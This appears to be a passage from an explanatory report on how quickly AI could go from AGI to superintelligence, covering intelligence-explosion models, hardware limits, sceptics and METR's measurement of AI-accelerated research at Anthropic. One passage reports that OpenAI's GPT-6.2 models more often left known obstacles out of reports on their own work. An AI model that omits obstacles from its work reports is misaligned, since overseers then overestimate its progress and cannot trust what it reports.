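| 32%, equivalent to threefold a year | 42 | 10.5 years |
| 2-fold | 17 | 4¼ years |
| 10-fold | 5 | 1¼ years |

The delay rules out a jump within days or weeks, but it doesn't rule out a step of little more than a year.

Ord examines this limit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In many models of AI research, AI ability rises to infinity at a finite date, called a vertical asymptote. This happens because the equations treat improvement as continuous, so every small gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, a gain has to go all the way round the feedback loop before it helps. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

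If the generation time never falls below some minimum, there can't be an asymptote, because a company can complete only a finite number of generations before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. An asymptote would require infinitely many generations in a finite period, so the generation time would have to fall quickly towards zero.

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months. Now suppose the times fall more slowly, with the *n*th generation taking 12/*n* months, which gives 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The company finishes ten generations after 35 months and a hundred after 62.

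Ord proves that an asymptote occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and ability grows without limit. If the times shrink fast enough, each generation need only add the same fixed amount of ability, but even enormous gains won't produce an asymptote when the total time is infinite.

Growth can still be extraordinarily fast if ability never becomes infinite. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 10, in invented units, and every three months its ability increases by the square of its current value. It rises to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million, and after a year it is around 22 quadrillion. This is faster than exponential growth, since the percentage gain keeps rising, but ability is finite on every date. In continuous equations, such growth occurs only in a narrow range of cases. Ord shows that when generations take a fixed time, it is the normal result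 if each generation's gain grows more than in proportion to its ability.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent might rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model itself never changed. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method for printing the most advanced chips, could take decades.

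In the path he finds plausible, progress is exponential at first, at the pace human researchers set, and then accelerates as AI shortens the generation time. When the generation time reaches its minimum, progress becomes exponential again but much faster, and it finally levels off as AI approaches a limit on intelligence or efficiency. He gives no dates or durations for these phases. He also warns that AI progress could be dangerously fast without an explosion, since a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-led progress every year.

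A company might shorten training runs or avoid some of them. Instead of starting a new run, it could keep improving a model it has already trained, through further training on particular skills or better tools. Chan and colleagues mention this option and also point out that more efficient training lets a company reach a given level of ability sooner. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, it could repeat a 90-day run in nine days, but the resulting system would be no stronger. To get a stronger system as well as a shorter run, it could split the gain, for example by training for 28 days with about three times as much effective compute as before. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go.

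Retraining therefore seems likely to add months, or a few years if each generation brings only a small gain. The AI Futures Project similarly found a modest slowdown when it added retraining to its model.

Ord's results also imply that an explosion is harder to recognise in advance. Suppose that a measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the usual economic model, that pattern means ability is heading for an asymptote. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, ability would be finite at every future date. A few months of measurements can't show whether there is an asymptote, because that depends on the whole future course of the feedback.

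Even if METR's time horizon really did become infinite, the AI that achieved this might not be superintelligent. The horizon would become infinite if an AI completed every task of the kind METR tests without error. Ord notes that such a system might still be unable to keep learning after training, or might need far more examples than a person does to learn something.

### Chips, power and money

If better software isn't enough to reach superintelligence, companies will need more or better chips, which usually take years to arrive. Suppose software reaches its limit when AI still needs 1,000 times more effective compute to become superintelligent. If hardware and investment keep growing at the rates Genewein and colleagues report, closing the gap takes a little over five years. If investment stops growing and only hardware keeps improving, it takes 17 years. If hardware improvement also slows,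 it could take several decades.

Investment is the trend most likely to slow. At 2.5-fold a year, spending rises nearly a hundredfold in five years and almost ten-thousandfold in ten, which no industry that is already large could sustain for long. Companies could pay for more of this growth if AI earned enough, but Genewein and colleagues think its earnings are hard to predict. Data centres are also limited by their need for energy, land, water and rare minerals. Genewein and colleagues mention putting them in orbit to avoid some of these limits, but this would bring new risks, such as damage to the ozone layer from rocket emissions.

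Doubling the number of chips doesn't always double the useful computation. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results. As models grow, the chips may spend more of their time moving data than calculating. Each additional chip would then contribute less, unless engineers find better ways to connect them.

Improving the chips has also required more and more people. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues answer that AI could supply the extra labour quickly. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many automated researchers for the same cost after about 15 months. But these automated researchers would still have to test their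 designs in a real factory.

AI might speed up construction too. Lifland thinks a year might be enough for a substantial effect, which is much less time than a construction project usually takes. That view depends on AI organising physical work as well as it writes code. Without that help, building adds years, or decades if investment stalls while a large gap remains.

### Missing ideas and deliberate delay

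Genewein and colleagues also consider the possibility that today's approach, training large neural networks on huge collections of data, can't produce AGI. That would delay AGI but not necessarily lengthen the step after it. The step becomes longer only if the approach works up to human level and then fails. Companies would then have to find a new approach, which might take a month or thirty years, since nobody can extrapolate the date of a discovery from past trends. They would, however, have many human-level AI researchers to help them search.

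Governments could also slow AI down on purpose. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider limiting how much AI abilities may increase within a given period. Under a hypothetical law that let effective compute double only once a year, a 100,000-fold gain would take nearly 17 years. Genewein and colleagues think a serious accident could create the political will for such limits. They also think competition between companies and countries would make limits harder to adopt, and development might move to places with weaker rules.

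This kind of delay could last decades if governments kept renewing the agreement, or end after a few months if one country broke it.

### Sceptics of a fast step

Some researchers doubt that AGI will lead rapidly to superintelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out one alternative in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). Genewein and colleagues summarise it as the possibility that AGI's effects will be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and will come slowly enough for societies to adapt without great disruption.

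This view is mainly about how AI will affect society, so it doesn't translate directly into a time from AGI to ASI. A laboratory could build a superintelligence in 2030 while hospitals and courts took another thirty years to change how they work. Chan and colleagues take a fast intelligence explosion seriously, but they accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time.

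Genewein and colleagues' argument about falling costs is a reason to expect AI to have larger effects even if its abilities stop improving. But Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the pace, since people would still have to reorganise their work around AI.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticises the growth assumption behind the idea of a singularity. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising until the curve reaches infinity, is a strong assumption. In natural systems, growth usually slows long before then and levels off in an S-shaped curve.

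Ord agrees that something will stop the curve, and doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite intelligence, but he replies that the curve only has to fit for a while. If the limit is many orders of magnitude above human level, AI could grow hyperbolically far into superintelligence before slowing. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest if the limit is close to human level, and nobody knows where it is. A step of about a year doesn't require hyperbolic growth either, because a steady tenfold speed-up would also cover Aschenbrenner's distance in that time.

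Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who have studied AI progress and economic growth, are prominent sceptics of an explosion through software alone. Their objection goes beyond ideas getting harder to find. According to Whitfill and Wu, a 2024 survey of evidence that the two wrote with Anson Ho found that returns to research could be high enough for explosive growth, though the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields. Whitfill and Wu add that high returns would be enough only if labour can replace computing power in research. If it can't, the scarcity of chips prevents a software-only explosion whatever the returns to labour, unless ideas get easier to find. The loop would then have to include factories, power stations and the investment to pay for them, so it could run no faster than companies can build.

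Erdil and Besiroglu also expect AGI to take a long time to arrive, but someone could accept that without expecting a long wait between AGI and ASI, or vice versa. The DeepMind report cites all of these sceptics but doesn't attribute a number of years for the step to any of them.

Genewein and colleagues describe two exponential trends that work against each other. AI contributes more to research, but research also gets harder. A small difference between the two rates can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose AI's help increases research output by 40% a year. If the effort needed rises by 35% a year, progress accelerates, but its pace takes 19 years to double. If the effort needed rises by 45% a year instead, progress slows down. Genewein and colleagues warn that this difference is hard to measure reliably in the early stages and that either rate may change later. They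 don't choose between months and decades.

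## What do measurements of AI-assisted research show so far?

AI companies already use AI in their own research, so outsiders can begin to check some of the numbers that forecasters have had to guess. The time from AGI to superintelligence depends partly on how much of the research AI does, how much faster research goes as a result, and whether that speed-up is growing. Companies most often publish AI's share of the work, but AI can do most of one kind of work without making a whole project much faster.

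### Shares of code and research

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be too high if those models overrate AI's contribution.

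Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent writing code. If AI instantly writes 80% of the code and nobody has to check it, the project takes 76 hours and goes 1.3 times as fast. If checking takes eight hours, it goes only 1.2 times as fast. Even an AI that wrote all the code perfectly would make the project just 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70 hours would remain.

If researchers spent no time on the 26% of work that Claude leads and as long as before on the rest, they would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be lower, because supervising Claude takes time, or higher, because Claude also helps with the other 74%.

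OpenAI rates its models on AI self-improvement, which Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes as the ability to help improve AI systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in this category, a first for a model that OpenAI has released to the public. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach the "High" threshold. The rating doesn't measure how much a model speeds up research.

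OpenAI also found that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. A company that relied on such reports could overestimate how much research its AI had finished.

### How much faster do researchers work?

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa used this to estimate how much faster a researcher works overall:

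*U* = [*b* · *g*^(σ − 1) + 1 − *b*]^(1/(σ − 1))

*U* is the researcher's overall speed-up, *b* is the share of working time spent coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster the researcher codes with AI. The elasticity σ now measures how easily extra code can make up for less of other work, such as planning experiments. At σ = 0, code and other work must stay in fixed proportion. At σ = 1, the formula becomes *U* = *g*^*b*, and merging eight times as much code means coding eight times as fast.

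The table shows the overall speed-up when coding is eight times as fast:

| Time spent coding before AI | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| One-third | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.8 |

If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, useful code can't grow by more than the researcher's total output, so in these cases it would less than double. Either the extra code can partly replace other work, or much of it is of little use. Kwa argues that coding agents alone plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast, but notes that others at METR disagree. A comment on his note describes the less favourable possibility, in which a team that can write code with less effort tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

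Researchers' own estimates have a similar problem. In a survey of AI use published in May (METR 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the *value* of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One likely reason is that AI makes it worthwhile to do many small tasks that people would otherwise skip.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive with AI as without it (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence because they came from quick Slack polls and because individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the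 same amount (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold productivity gain from AI to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose all of it and have its technical employees work four hours for every one they work now. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

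Even a true twelvefold gain for each person would speed up the company's progress by much less, since progress also depends on computing power. If labour has one-third of the weight in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, twelve times as much labour multiplies research effort, and so the company's pace, by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3.

A randomised trial avoids relying on people's impressions. METR has run one that randomly assigned each of a developer's tasks to be done with or without AI, then compared how long they took. But in February METR (2026) reported that recruiting and keeping developers was becoming harder, partly because more of them didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Those who refuse probably include many who gain the most from AI, so a trial without them would tend to understate the speed-up.

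### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures a whole company's progress rather than individual productivity. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and internal surveys. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

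The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

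METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If so, software progress must have sped up by a larger factor than total progress. Under the yearly growth factors from Genewein and colleagues, better algorithms supply a little under half of the growth in effective compute. If the rest kept its old pace, algorithmic progress would have to be about three times as fast for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast. This assumes the index rises in proportion to orders of magnitude of effective compute, which may not be true.

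METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI contributes 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This speed-up led Lifland and colleagues to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

The 80% is a judgement, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and credited it to reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if people did all the research behind it.

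### How far to trust the doubling

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual ability, which would make later progress look too fast. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which could make the comparison misleading.

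The choice of tasks also affects what an index measures. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which AI carries out a series of actions, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. He considers Anthropic's index better for spotting the start of a feedback loop. But the same emphasis makes it a poorer guide to how soon AI will surpass people in every other field, which it must do to count as ASI.

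METR says its estimate might be too high because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, and because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR says the estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated growth in AI's real-world effects.

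Outsiders can't assess all of this themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

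### Did Anthropic already know?

METR's result is closer to Anthropic's own estimates than the headlines suggest. In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

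In September Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR's newer estimate of a doubling doesn't contradict this, because it includes acceleration from every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, a total speedup of 2x means a speedup of 1.8x from AI alone. AI alone would double the pace if the total reached 2.25x, which is well within METR's range, so the September finding may be right, but only narrowly.

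The small difference between 1.8 and 2 matters for Anthropic's safety rules. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference hardly matters for the time from AGI to superintelligence, which depends much more on whether the speed-up continues to grow.

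### Is the speed-up growing?

The published estimates have risen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by thezvi, cites a figure of at least 1.5 from the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9.

METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer, unreleased models, so these figures don't show that the speed-up rose from 1.5 to 1.9 within a few weeks. The newer models' scores raised the average since October 2025, as one would expect if progress were still accelerating. But with so few models, a couple of unusually good ones could have the same effect, and all three figures lie within METR's confidence interval.

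The METR survey from May also suggests that the benefit from AI is growing. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. By these estimates, the gain over working without AI more than tripled in the first year but would grow by only half in the second. Anthropic's staff reported a much faster rise, from six times to twelve times in a few months.

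The speed-up from AI can grow without becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity rises about 9% for each point on Epoch's index, below the 15% needed for the speed-up to sustain itself, and METR's report doesn't settle whether that rate has changed. If productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the latest internal model, as staff reported, the gain would reach 15% per point only if the newer model scored no more than about five points higher. A gap of eight points would match the old rate of 9%. Anthropic's index may also weigh tasks differently from Epoch's, so a point on one may not equal a point on the other.

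METR's findings still make the negative judgement less certain. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current assessment. A company can also double its pace once and then stay at that speed, which wouldn't be self-sustaining acceleration.

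### Two rejected papers

An AI that speeds up its users can still be poor at doing research alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions that other researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

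Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, because an agent that succeeds on 30% of such questions would still fail both almost half the time. But the results fit the idea that AI can write and run experiments before it can reliably judge which ones are worth doing.

METR's later findings at Anthropic support this reading. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. As McCandlish understood it, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. The models behind the latest gains are newer than those Kirgis and colleagues tested, so a new test might give different results.

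### Before and after full automation

All of these measurements come from research that people still direct. The disputed interval begins at AGI or, in many forecasts, once AI has fully taken over AI research. Progress before that point brings it closer but does not necessarily shorten the time from there to superintelligence.

A twofold speed-up today could lead to very different speeds later. Suppose two companies each report in 2026 that AI has cut a 100-hour research project to 50 hours. At the first, 40 of the remaining hours are spent waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, so full automation could make the project at most 2.5 times as fast as it was originally. At the second, only four hours are unavoidable, so full automation could make it up to 25 times as fast. At those speeds, work that would originally have taken ten years would take four years at the first company and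 less than five months at the second.

To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how much faster a company's research goes when it adds automated researchers without adding chips, and whether AI chooses experiments better than people do. METR examined possible limits from experiment compute, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks, so the public can't see the part of the evidence most relevant to how fast research would go after full automation.
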